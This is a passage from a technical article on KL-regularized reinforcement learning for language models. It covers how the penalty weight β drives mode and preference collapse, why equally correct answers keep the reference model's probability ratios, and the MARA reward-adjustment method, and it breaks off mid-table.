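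The reward scale also grows if the reference model is updated during training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for agents that penalizes divergence from the recent checkpoint that generated the training data, instead of from a fixed starting model. In the version that treats whole responses, each round's target is that checkpoint's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). If each round reaches its target exactly and the next round starts from there, the policy after n rounds is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(n·r/β). A penalty that looks strong in every round can therefore still allow near-total collapse over a long run. At β = 1, ten rounds would give the five answers the probabilities in the β = 0.1 column of the table, and fifty rounds would give them those in the β = 0.02 column.

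### When a rarer answer overtakes a commoner one

Narrowing doesn't always favour what the reference model favoured. Let a be a common output and b a rarer one with a higher reward. They are equally likely in the target when the reward term exactly cancels the reference term:

β = (r(b) − r(a)) / log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))

Answer a is more likely than b above this threshold and less likely below it. As β falls, B overtakes A at β = 1.04, C overtakes B at 0.43, D overtakes C at 0.25, and E overtakes D at 0.14. Each of the five answers is therefore the most likely one over some range of β, and the distribution is most varied near the middle of this sequence.

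GX-Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on their 100-token problem. One mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The other had a reward of 1.0 but was nearly seven times rarer, with a log-probability of about −5.95. According to the formula, the rarer mode should become the more probable one when β falls below 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The team trained an initially uniform policy for 3,000 steps, with 32 samples per step. The trained policy favored the more common mode at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

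This agrees with the prediction, although any threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 would have agreed too. The problem was also easy to explore, because training drew 96,000 samples from only 100 possible outputs. The result shows that gradient training can find the target when the policy samples every output many times, which a language model cannot do with whole texts.

Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the rarity, a modest reduction in β can promote very rare outputs. A reward lead of 0.1 overcomes a thousandfold difference in reference probability at β = 0.0145 and a millionfold difference at β = 0.0072. GX-Chen and colleagues describe setting β as choosing between better outputs that the reference model rarely produces and worse ones that it produces often. A developer who wants to find good but unusual answers has a reason to lower β, even though doing so concentrates the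 target distribution.

### From single outputs to groups

Users usually care about groups of outputs, such as all the replies that recommend the same film, more than about exact strings. A group's multiplier, the average of exp(r/β) within it, can be restated as an effective reward

F(G) = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs in G)

The odds formula then holds for groups, with F in place of r. If all outputs in a group have the same reward, F(G) equals that reward, and the overtaking threshold applies to groups unchanged. For example, if the reference model recommends a film in a thousand different wordings, each with probability 0.00001, those wordings together count as one option with probability 0.01.

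When rewards vary within a group, the effective reward lies between the group's average and its highest reward. As β decreases, it moves from near the average to near the highest reward, so changing β can change which of two groups has the higher effective reward.

Suppose replies A and E recommend one film, while B, C and D recommend another. A is a poor reply and E is an excellent one. Under the reference model, the first film has 45% of the probability and an average reward of 0.29, compared with 0.65 for the second. At β = 1, the effective rewards are 0.33 for the first film and 0.67 for the second, and the first film's share drops to 37%. At β = 0.1, both effective rewards are about 0.78, and its share is 46%. At β = 0.02, they are 0.96 and 0.87, and its share is 99%. When β is this small, the model nearly always recommends the first film because E has the highest reward, even though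 most of the reference model's replies recommending that film were poor.

### Does a positive probability rule out collapse?

Mode collapse can occur even when every output keeps a positive probability (full support), as the five-answer example shows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves full support and incorrectly presents the proof as a guarantee against mode collapse.

At β = 0.02, all five answers have positive probability, but A, the most probable answer under the reference model, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A system drawing a million answers per second would need more than 900 years, on average, to produce it once. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes that the target concentrates near the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weight goes to zero. The paper treats full support as a safeguard throughout that range, although the effective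 number of outputs can fall arbitrarily close to 1.

The theorem guarantees little under the paper's settings. The paper trains a generator, which corrupts a step in a mathematical solution, against a reward model, which judges whether the step is correct. The generator gets a reward of 1 if a corrupted step passes as correct, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The KL penalty and an added entropy bonus each have a weight of 0.01. The formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for the target distribution with both terms divides rewards by the sum of the two weights, 0.02. If one corrupted step fools the reward model 60% of the time and another fools it 50% of the time, their expected rewards differ by 0.1, which multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e⁵ ≈ 148. For a step that always succeeds compared with one that always fails, the factor is about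 5 × 10²¹.

The generator may still produce varied errors in practice, because if it repeated one mistake, the reward model would learn to detect it and the generator's reward would fall. This variety would come from updates to the reward model rather than from the positive probabilities in the theorem.

The KL penalty discourages a policy from dropping outputs that the reference model can produce, but it prevents the policy from giving probability to any output that the reference model cannot produce. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this to rewards that depend only on success. If the reference model never succeeds, no policy with a finite KL can succeed either, so the best policy is the reference model itself. If the reference model always succeeds, it is again the best policy, because all the outputs it can produce earn the same reward.

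A stronger version of the theorem does limit collapse. Because Z is at most exp(r_max/β), every output satisfies

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β)

If all rewards lie within β of each other, every output keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. In the example at β = 1, the formula guarantees that A keeps at least 45% of its reference probability, and it actually keeps 72%. At β = 0.02, the guaranteed fraction falls to e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls for tuning β, and the inequality provides a guide. β has to be comparable to the differences in reward among the outputs worth keeping.

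*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a different argument for the KL penalty, based on length. It covers training without known correct answers, where the model is rewarded for giving the answer most samples agree on. A model could get this reward by always producing the same reasoning. The paper argues that the KL penalty for doing so grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, which makes the strategy unattractive. The proof assumes that such a collapse changes the probabilities by some minimum amount at a constant fraction of the tokens.

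For long outputs, the KL penalty helps preserve variety in wording. If the reference model's log-probability averages −0.5 per token, always producing the same 1,000-token text has a KL of 500 nats. Even at β = 0.001, that deducts 0.5 from the reward. But the penalty for collapsing onto a single answer, while still wording it in many ways, doesn't depend on length. If 30% of the reference model's outputs reach a certain answer, restricting the policy to those outputs has a KL of −log 0.3 ≈ 1.2 nats. At β = 0.001 the deduction is 0.0012, so a reward advantage only slightly larger than that makes the collapse worthwhile. A model can therefore settle on one answer and still never repeat its reasoning word for word.

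## When people disagree: a 70–30 preference after training

Suppose someone asks a model to suggest a drink. Of the people who compare the two replies, 70% prefer "coffee" and 30% prefer "tea". Even if the reward model predicts this split exactly, the target distribution may be far from 70–30. A small β exaggerates the majority preference, and a reference model that favours one answer can outweigh people's preferences.

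### The two-answer policy

To find the rewards, let q be the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers coffee. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many comparisons minimizes the average loss

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The derivative is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The fitted model therefore scores coffee log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 above tea. Only the difference matters, so we can set the two rewards to log 0.7 and log 0.3. The multiplier exp(r/β) is then 0.7 or 0.3 raised to the power 1/β, and the target distribution is proportional to

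π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves this result for any two answers. The table gives the probability of coffee for three reference models.

| Coffee under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |

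The first row shows the effect of β alone, because the reference model gives both answers equal probability. There, β = 1 reproduces the population's 70–30 split, and any smaller value gives the majority's answer more than 70%. The value 1 is special only because Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log-odds.

In the β = 1 column, coffee gets 21% or 95% depending on what the reference model already favoured, although 70% of people prefer coffee in both cases.

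*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the population's shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both outputs equal probability, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. Even a 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

The paper extends the formula to several answers with the Plackett–Luce model, a generalization of Bradley–Terry in which p(y) is the share of people whose favourite answer is y. In its example, an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the minimum wage gets 99.996% of the probability after training, and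 the other three answers, which 45% of people chose, share the remaining 0.004%.

The two distortions can cancel. If the reference model gives coffee 10%, the target gives it 70% at β ≈ 0.28. But if the reference model gives coffee 90%, coffee stays above 90% however strong the penalty is, so no value of β brings it to 70%. Developers use one β for many prompts, so they can't rely on cancellation.

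### What "preference collapse" means

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of the second distortion "preference collapse". If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0 or 1, the target does too, whatever people prefer. A 99–1 split is nearly as bad. At β = 1, if the reference model gives coffee 1%, the target gives it 2.3%.

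The paper describes the danger as a disregard for minority opinions, but here the majority's preference is the one that nearly disappears. An appendix also applies the term to small β, noting that at β = 0.1 any answer with more than 70% support ends up above 99% probability. The two cases should be kept separate, because lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but also exaggerates the majority.

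Researchers had often attributed biased outputs to the reward model, either because a single reward function can't express the views of a varied population or because the model overfits limited data. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing the KL penalty with related divergences doesn't remove it. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the policy is still moving toward a biased target.

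They also looked for lopsided reference probabilities in two openly available language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and calculated how the reference model would divide its probability between them. One response usually got nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences between the two were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since every additional token lowers a text's probability. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a text of 100 tokens is about 22,000 times as likely as one of 120 tokens.

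This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. Both texts might recommend coffee, and a longer one might be unlikely only because the same reply can be worded in so many ways. The reference model's preference for coffee depends on the total probability of all replies that recommend it, which could be close to 50% even when one text in every pair is much more likely than the other.

### A bonus that matches the shares

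Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching if each output's probability is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all outputs. For two answers, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry shares. They then ask what should replace the KL penalty to make this policy optimal. Let R(π(y)) be an unknown bonus that depends only on an output's own probability, and maximize

Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]

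with the probabilities summing to 1. As in the derivation of the target distribution, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant:

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

A preference-matching policy satisfies r(y) = log π(y) + constant. The two terms with R are together the derivative of π R(π), so the condition becomes

d/dπ [π R(π)] = −log π + constant

Integrating and dividing by π gives

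R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum, because each adds the same amount to the average under every policy. C₁ adds C₁, and C₂/π adds C₂ for each possible output. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the remedy is to maximize the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. Unlike the KL penalty, this objective has no bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* keeps both the entropy bonus and the bonus for likely text, and gives them separate weights.

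The match holds between individual texts, but not necessarily between the views they express. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a reply recommending coffee, each with reward log 0.7, and 10 ways to word one recommending tea, each with reward log 0.3. Any coffee text is 7/3 times as likely as any tea text, as intended, but the coffee texts together get 700/703, or 99.6%, of the probability. If tea had the 1,000 wordings and coffee the 10, coffee would get 2.3%. Plackett–Luce treats every wording as a separate candidate, so a view gains probability by having more ways to express it.

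### Why the plain version produced unreadable text

This effect favors nonsense even more, because far more strings are meaningless than meaningful. Even if 10²⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings were sensible replies, each would need a reward about 170 points higher than that of a typical nonsense string for the sensible replies to get half the probability in total. By comparison, a 3-point lead already corresponds to a 95% preference. The KL penalty avoids this problem because the reference model gives nonsense strings very little total probability.

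Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. On 12,500 test prompts, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after training with the KL penalty and 2,343.56 after training with the plain entropy bonus, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 2,300 equally likely tokens at each step. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.48 with the KL penalty and only 7.15 with the entropy bonus, but one of its printed outputs with the entropy bonus still degenerates into repeating the word "thank".

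The conditional version of the method treats an output as natural if the reference model gives it at least some threshold probability. Natural outputs get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. The target distribution is then proportional to exp(r) for natural outputs and to π_ref · exp(r) for the rest, so the relative probabilities of natural outputs match the Bradley–Terry preferences, while unlikely outputs stay unlikely.

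Suppose the reference model assigns 9% probability to coffee, 81% to tea, and the remaining 10% to a million nonsense strings. Let exp(r) be 0.7 for coffee, 0.3 for tea, and 0.01 for each nonsense string, and let the threshold be 5%.

| Objective | Coffee | Tea | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 20.5% | 79.2% | 0.3% |
| Plain entropy bonus | 0.007% | 0.003% | 99.99% |
| Conditional version | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% |

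The conditional version gives coffee and tea their proper shares and keeps nonsense even rarer than the KL penalty does. It depends on the threshold to separate natural from unnatural text, and Xiao and colleagues concede that their way of doing this is somewhat arbitrary. A sensible but unpopular answer that falls below the threshold would still get too little probability because its reference probability is low.

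### How close the trained models came

To test the conditional version, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each test prompt. They compared how the trained policy divided its probability between the two with how the reward model did, using the KL divergence from the first split to the second. A perfect match would average zero. These are their two main comparisons:

| Model and training | Matching divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
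|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, conditional | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, conditional | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The text stayed readable, so the conditional version solved the plain version's main problem. It also had a lower divergence than the KL penalty at every other setting tested.

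The match was still poor. For a pair on which the reward model predicts 70–30, the divergence is at most 1.20, which occurs when the policy always gives the less popular answer. The Llama-2-7B policy averaged 1.57, so it often contradicted strong preferences. The measure also compares exact texts, so differences in length may account for much of the remaining mismatch.

The OPT-1.3B result is for β = 0.1, and in these experiments Xiao and colleagues divide the fitted reward by β before using it. This turns a 70–30 preference into 99.98–0.02 before the policy is trained to match it. They defend the rescaling by arguing that a fitted reward model is imperfect and β can help calibrate it. With β = 1, the setting their theory requires, the best result for OPT-1.3B was a smaller drop, from 1.17 to 0.89.

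The entropy fell in both comparisons, even though the method is built around an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model may have focused on outputs above the threshold. The thresholds they used, from 0.1 to 0.5, support this explanation if they apply to individual tokens. They almost certainly do, because a reply of a hundred tokens hardly ever has a probability above 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives one token 60% and ten others 4% each, all with equal rewards. With a threshold of 0.3, the likely token's weight becomes 1 and the others keep 0.04 each. The likely token's probability rises to 71%, and the entropy falls from 1.59 to 1.26.

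A token-level threshold could also explain why the responses became more than twice as long. The reference term, which would lower a token's score, doesn't apply to tokens above the threshold, so the policy can raise its total score by writing more of them. If the reported entropies are averages per token, as values near 1 suggest, the total entropy of a Llama-2-7B response rose from about 113 to 201 nats because the responses got longer. The experiments didn't measure the range of opinions the trained models expressed, so these results don't show that it widened.

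### Should a model reproduce the spread of opinion?

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that exaggerates the majority could mislead the chain. The researchers want preference matching only for questions without a single correct answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* adds that many people now get information from language models, and that these models may reinforce dominant views if they nearly always give the majority's answer.

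Matching is harder to defend when someone wants advice and sees only one reply. A policy that matches the 70–30 split recommends coffee to a random 70% of users and tea to the rest, so a user gets the drink they prefer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Always recommending coffee would suit 70% of users, and asking them what they like would suit nearly all of them. The restaurant chain, too, would learn more from one reply that states the split than from one random draw. Matching is most useful when someone draws many samples to estimate the population's preferences.

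The reason people disagreed also matters. A 70–30 split could mean that 70% of people always prefer coffee, or that everyone prefers coffee 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't distinguish these cases from the comparisons, but only the first has a minority to represent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also distinguishes between harmless variation and error. If people have no strong preference between two synonyms, a model should keep using both. But if raters make mistakes, exaggerating the majority preference removes noise, as a vote does. If each rater independently recognises the better answer 70% of the time, the majority of 11 raters is right 92% of the time, while a policy that matches individual ratings is wrong 30% of the time.

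The paper reports that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset it uses, and that much of this is probably random noise. It also reports that its method worked best with more concentration than proportional representation would require. Developers therefore need to know how much of the disagreement is noise before deciding how closely a model should match it, and they can't determine this from pairwise choices alone.

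Condorcet consistency is a rival aim from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always outputs that answer when one exists. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, call this a natural requirement. They study training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that people prefer. If the opponent in the drink example always recommends coffee, a policy that recommends tea with probability t wins 0.5 − 0.2t of the comparisons. Its win rate is highest at t = 0, so the solution of the game is to recommend coffee every time.

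The game gives a mixture only if there is no Condorcet winner. This happens when majorities form a cycle, for example if two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The solution is then to give each answer a third of the time. Shi and colleagues describe such mixtures as preserving the diversity of preferences. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward beats all the others, so cycles can't occur. Condorcet consistency then requires a single answer unless there is a tie for first place.

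Condorcet consistency and preference matching therefore conflict whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds and people disagree. In the drink example, Condorcet consistency requires coffee 100% of the time, while preference matching requires it 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth way of turning preferences into payoffs can guarantee that the game has a unique solution matching the population's shares. The choice between the two aims depends on whether the model is supposed to make a collective decision or represent the people who disagree.

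### Overridable defaults and chosen targets

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) take a less absolute view in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They accept that a narrow default can be useful when the model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. A model that usually suggests recipes with meat should stop doing so once it learns that the user is vegan. On this view, the model's ability to recommend tea to someone who asks for it matters more than its 99.98% rate of recommending coffee.

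Their experiments suggest that one-sided training can damage this ability too. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. By the end, Llama-3.1 could hardly follow such instructions or even identify which answer belonged to which side. A little extra training on identifying the sides restored both abilities to over 90% and left the default mostly unchanged.

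The formula for the target distribution doesn't predict this. A prompt that asks for the collectivist answer has its own reference distribution and rewards, and the training data contained no such prompts. The damage must have spread through the parameters that all prompts share. The training was deliberately more one-sided than a 70–30 preference, so the results don't show how much ordinary disagreement would harm this ability.

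Dierking and colleagues also propose letting developers choose the mix of perspectives instead of deriving it from the reward. They add a second penalty to the usual objective, with weight w, on the KL divergence from the model's mix to the chosen one. Because this penalty applies to perspectives, a perspective no longer gains probability by having more wordings. Responses within each perspective keep the same proportions as under the usual objective. The optimal mix of perspectives is a weighted geometric average of the mix under the usual objective and the chosen mix, with weights in the ratio β to w.

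In the drink example with an even reference model, β = 0.1 and a chosen mix of 70–30, coffee gets 99% if w = 0.1 and 82% if w = 1. If w stays at 1 and β approaches zero, coffee gets 84% instead of the usual 100%. The minority answer therefore keeps some probability even under strong reward optimization, but the result matches the chosen mix exactly only if w is very large.

Their practical version pools responses to many prompts about the same value and compares the overall mix with the target. It doesn't enforce the mix on each prompt, because they doubt that a model should change its position when someone repeats the same question. In two preliminary tests, the method brought the mix on one value closer to the target while training increased reward on another value. However, a model could meet a 70–30 target by always taking one side on 70 questions and the other side on 30, so anyone who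 repeated a question would still see only one view.

Developers who want a model to reflect a 70–30 split also need to measure that split among people, because a model's own answers are a poor guide to it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open-weight models to write out probabilities for which of 300 US airports various travellers would fly to. Each model's top destinations quickly became stable when the researchers repeated the question, but different models disagreed widely. Among Llama models of different sizes, the five most likely destinations were identical in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. The study tested consistency rather than agreement with real travellers, but such different distributions can't all describe the same population.

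## When several answers are equally correct

If someone asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, the answers 11, 13, 17 and 19 are all correct. An automatic checker gives each of them a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0. Because the correct answers have equal rewards, the amplification that turns a 70–30 preference into near-unanimity cannot happen among them. The target distribution can still be lopsided, because it keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the correct answers.

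### How accurate the target is

Let p be the reference model's accuracy on a prompt, meaning the total probability it gives to correct outputs. The multiplier exp(r/β) is exp(1/β) for every correct output and 1 for every incorrect one. The normalizer is therefore p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p, and the target's accuracy is

p* = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,026. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the multiplier raises the combined weight of its correct outputs from 0.01 to 220.3. The incorrect outputs keep their combined weight of 0.99, so the target is right 99.6% of the time.

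| Reference accuracy | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

The formula is simpler in log-odds:

log(p*/(1 − p*)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

The log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1/β on every prompt, however hard it is. Raising accuracy from 1% to 99% takes 9.2 nats, which means β ≈ 0.109. Raising it from 0.01% to 99% takes 13.8 nats, or β ≈ 0.072, so a starting accuracy a hundred times lower needs a β only a third smaller.

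As β goes to zero, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on correctness, because the correct outputs tie for the highest reward. Sampling repeatedly from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers gives samples from this limit without any training. This takes 1/p attempts on average per correct answer, where p is the probability that the reference model answers correctly.

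### The ratio rule

For two correct outputs a and b, the reward difference is zero, and the odds formula reduces to

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)

β has dropped out. GX-Chen and colleagues draw the consequence that lowering the penalty never helps a rare correct answer to catch up with a common one, and they note that the rule also holds when the penalty is the forward KL. They credit Dang and colleagues with an earlier special case, a choice among several equally good actions and one bad one.

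Suppose the reference model answers the prime-number question correctly half the time, with a strong preference for 13.

| Answer | Reference | β = 1 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 30% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 17 | 15% | 21.9% | 30% |
| 11 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 9% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 26.9% | 0% |

In every column, 13 is 60 times as likely as 19, and the effective number of correct answers is 2.5. If the wrong answers are initially 15, with probability 30%, and 12, with probability 20%, the effective number of all answers falls from 4.5 to 2.5 only because 15 and 12 disappear. A diversity measure that counts wrong answers would therefore fall even though users lose nothing they want.

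Every correct answer is at least as likely in the target as in the reference model, because the probability of each is multiplied by the same factor, p*/p, which lies between 1 and 1/p. In the example, the probability of 19 doubles from 0.5% to 1%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples rises from 39% to 63%. If the rewards were equal and a trained model can no longer find a correct answer that the reference model could, the formula does not explain the loss. Experiments can look for such losses by sampling each problem many times.

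GX-Chen and colleagues checked the rule on their problem with 100 possible outputs, using four values of β from 0.0001 to 0.25 and equal rewards for all correct outputs. The trained policy never gave a correct output that was rare under the reference distribution a higher probability than one that was common. The policy started uniform, so it had to learn from the penalty which outputs were more likely under the reference distribution.

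A rare method of solving a problem can become more common than a frequently used one if it is more reliable, even though the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct outputs stays the same. Suppose the reference model uses one method in 80% of its attempts and succeeds with it 10% of the time, and uses a second method in the other 20% and succeeds 90% of the time. Then 8% of all its outputs are correct and use the first method, while 18% are correct and use the second. As β goes to zero, the second method's share of outputs rises from 20% to 69%.

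The rule also requires the rewards to be exactly equal. If a developer adds 0.01 to the reward of short correct answers, then at β = 0.001 the target favours them by an extra factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Rescaling the rewards, however, keeps equal rewards equal. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) standardizes rewards within each group of samples, which widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to about 10 when 1% of the samples are correct. All the correct samples still get the same score, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change.

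### Is an inherited preference a collapse?

The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists equal verifiable rewards among the settings in which the target tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. In their October 2025 preprint, GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. The prime-number target fails that test because 19 has a probability of only 1%.

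But the reference model fails it too. Nineteen of its correct answers already had a share of 1% each among correct answers, and these shares are the same in the target. If collapse means losing modes that the reference model had, the formula causes no collapse among equally correct answers, so the claim that the objective itself induces it is wrong in this case.

A model that almost never answers 19 is still a practical problem, however we describe it. Weakening the penalty, training for longer or exploring more widely cannot fix it if training reaches its target, because under the ratio rule the target itself gives 19 a probability of 1%.

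### The 1-or-2 experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equal rewards on a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, to generate either 1 or 2 uniformly at random. A reply of 1 or 2 in the required format earned a reward of 1.0, and any other reply earned 0. The team trained the model for about 500 steps in each run, using several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.1.

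Most runs learned the format and reached an average reward near 1. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. For most of these, it was the answer "1", which was already more likely under the original model.

This is more collapse than the ratio rule predicts. If 70% of the original model's valid replies were 1, the target would still give 2 in the other 30% at every β in the experiment. A run that gives only 1 matches the target only if the original model hardly ever wrote 2. A run that settled on 2 can't match it, because the target always gives more probability to whichever answer the original model gave more often. The target explains which answer most runs gave, but the training must have caused the other answer to disappear.

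*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same pattern in several areas of reinforcement learning where many outcomes earn equal or nearly equal rewards. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to the reverse KL that training uses to approach its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to small values of β in models that cannot represent the fully correct target.

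The reward could not penalize this failure because the checker scored one reply at a time. The prompt asked for a random choice, but a model that always answers 1 still earns the maximum reward. The experiment also used only one model and one prompt, so it shows that collapse beyond the target can happen easily, but not how common it is on real tasks.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target distribution by changing the reward. They start from the overtaking threshold, at which the rarer of two outputs has a reward higher by exactly β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. No β meets this condition when the rewards are equal. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps β fixed and adjusts the rewards so that the condition holds for every pair of good outputs.

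The method first needs a threshold τ that separates good outputs from the rest. With rewards of 1 and 0, any τ above 0 and up to 1 picks out the correct outputs. The next step is to choose an anchor z, the good output to which the reference model gives the highest probability. In practice the algorithm picks it from the current batch of samples. Each good output then receives the adjusted reward

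r̄(y) = r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

and every output below the threshold keeps its original reward. The anchor's own reward doesn't change, because the logarithm is zero for y = z. Any other good output gets a bonus that grows with its rarity.

Putting the adjusted reward into the formula for the target cancels the reference probability:

π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

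The right-hand side is the same for every good output, so the target gives them all the same probability. For the prime numbers at β = 0.1, the anchor is 13.

| Answer | Reference probability | Adjusted reward | Weight before rescaling | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 6,608 | 25% |
| 17 | 0.15 | 1.069 | 6,608 | 25% |
| 11 | 0.045 | 1.190 | 6,608 | 25% |
| 19 | 0.005 | 1.409 | 6,608 | 25% |
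| Wrong answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.002% |

The effective number of answers is now 4. The bonus is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 the answer 19 would need a reward of only 1.004.

The method can also handle unequal rewards because it uses the anchor's reward as the base for every good output. Two good answers that a reward model scores 0.1 apart become equally likely, even at a β that would otherwise put the odds above 10⁴³ to 1. However, the target distribution no longer gives an excellent output more probability than one that barely passes the threshold.

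On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned the format and also learned to give the two answers nearly equally often. Over the course of training, they were as accurate as the ordinary runs and more varied, with either direction of KL penalty. The algorithm had to sample the answer 2 before it could promote it, so the original model must have written it reasonably often. MARA would give a large bonus to a correct answer with a probability of one in a million, but training would almost never sample that answer.

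### What a flat target leaves out

For good outputs, the adjusted reward minus the KL penalty works out as

r(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y)

Only the last term depends on the output, and its average is β times the entropy. MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus on outputs that pass the threshold and keeps the KL penalty on the rest. The conditional method of Xiao and colleagues is similar, but it gives the entropy bonus to outputs that have high probability under the reference model, whereas MARA selects them by reward alone.

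A flat target removes the reference model's prior where the reward is high, which matters when the reward doesn't capture every fault. A program can pass every test and be unreadable, and a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The reference model's probabilities carry some information about such faults because it learned them from text that people wrote. Korbak defended the prior by arguing that nobody should trust a reward model blindly.

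The target is also flat over texts, so an answer with more acceptable wordings gets more probability, as it does under the plain entropy bonus. Longer texts gain the most probability because there are many more of them. A correct solution with 100 more tokens than the anchor, at an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, gets a bonus of 50β. Without a length limit, there would be infinitely many correct texts, and no flat distribution over them would exist.

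Real training stays far from this extreme because it samples from a model that starts near the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues say their larger experiments test whether a more varied target helps even if training stops early, which is what matters in practice.

### Creative questions

The first of these experiments used rewards from a learned reward model instead of a checker. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The trained model then answered each prompt in a separate test set ten times, and a second reward model scored the answers. The team compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, an algorithm that measures each sample's reward against the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt.

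| Training | Reward in training | Reward from second model | Variety of phrases | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
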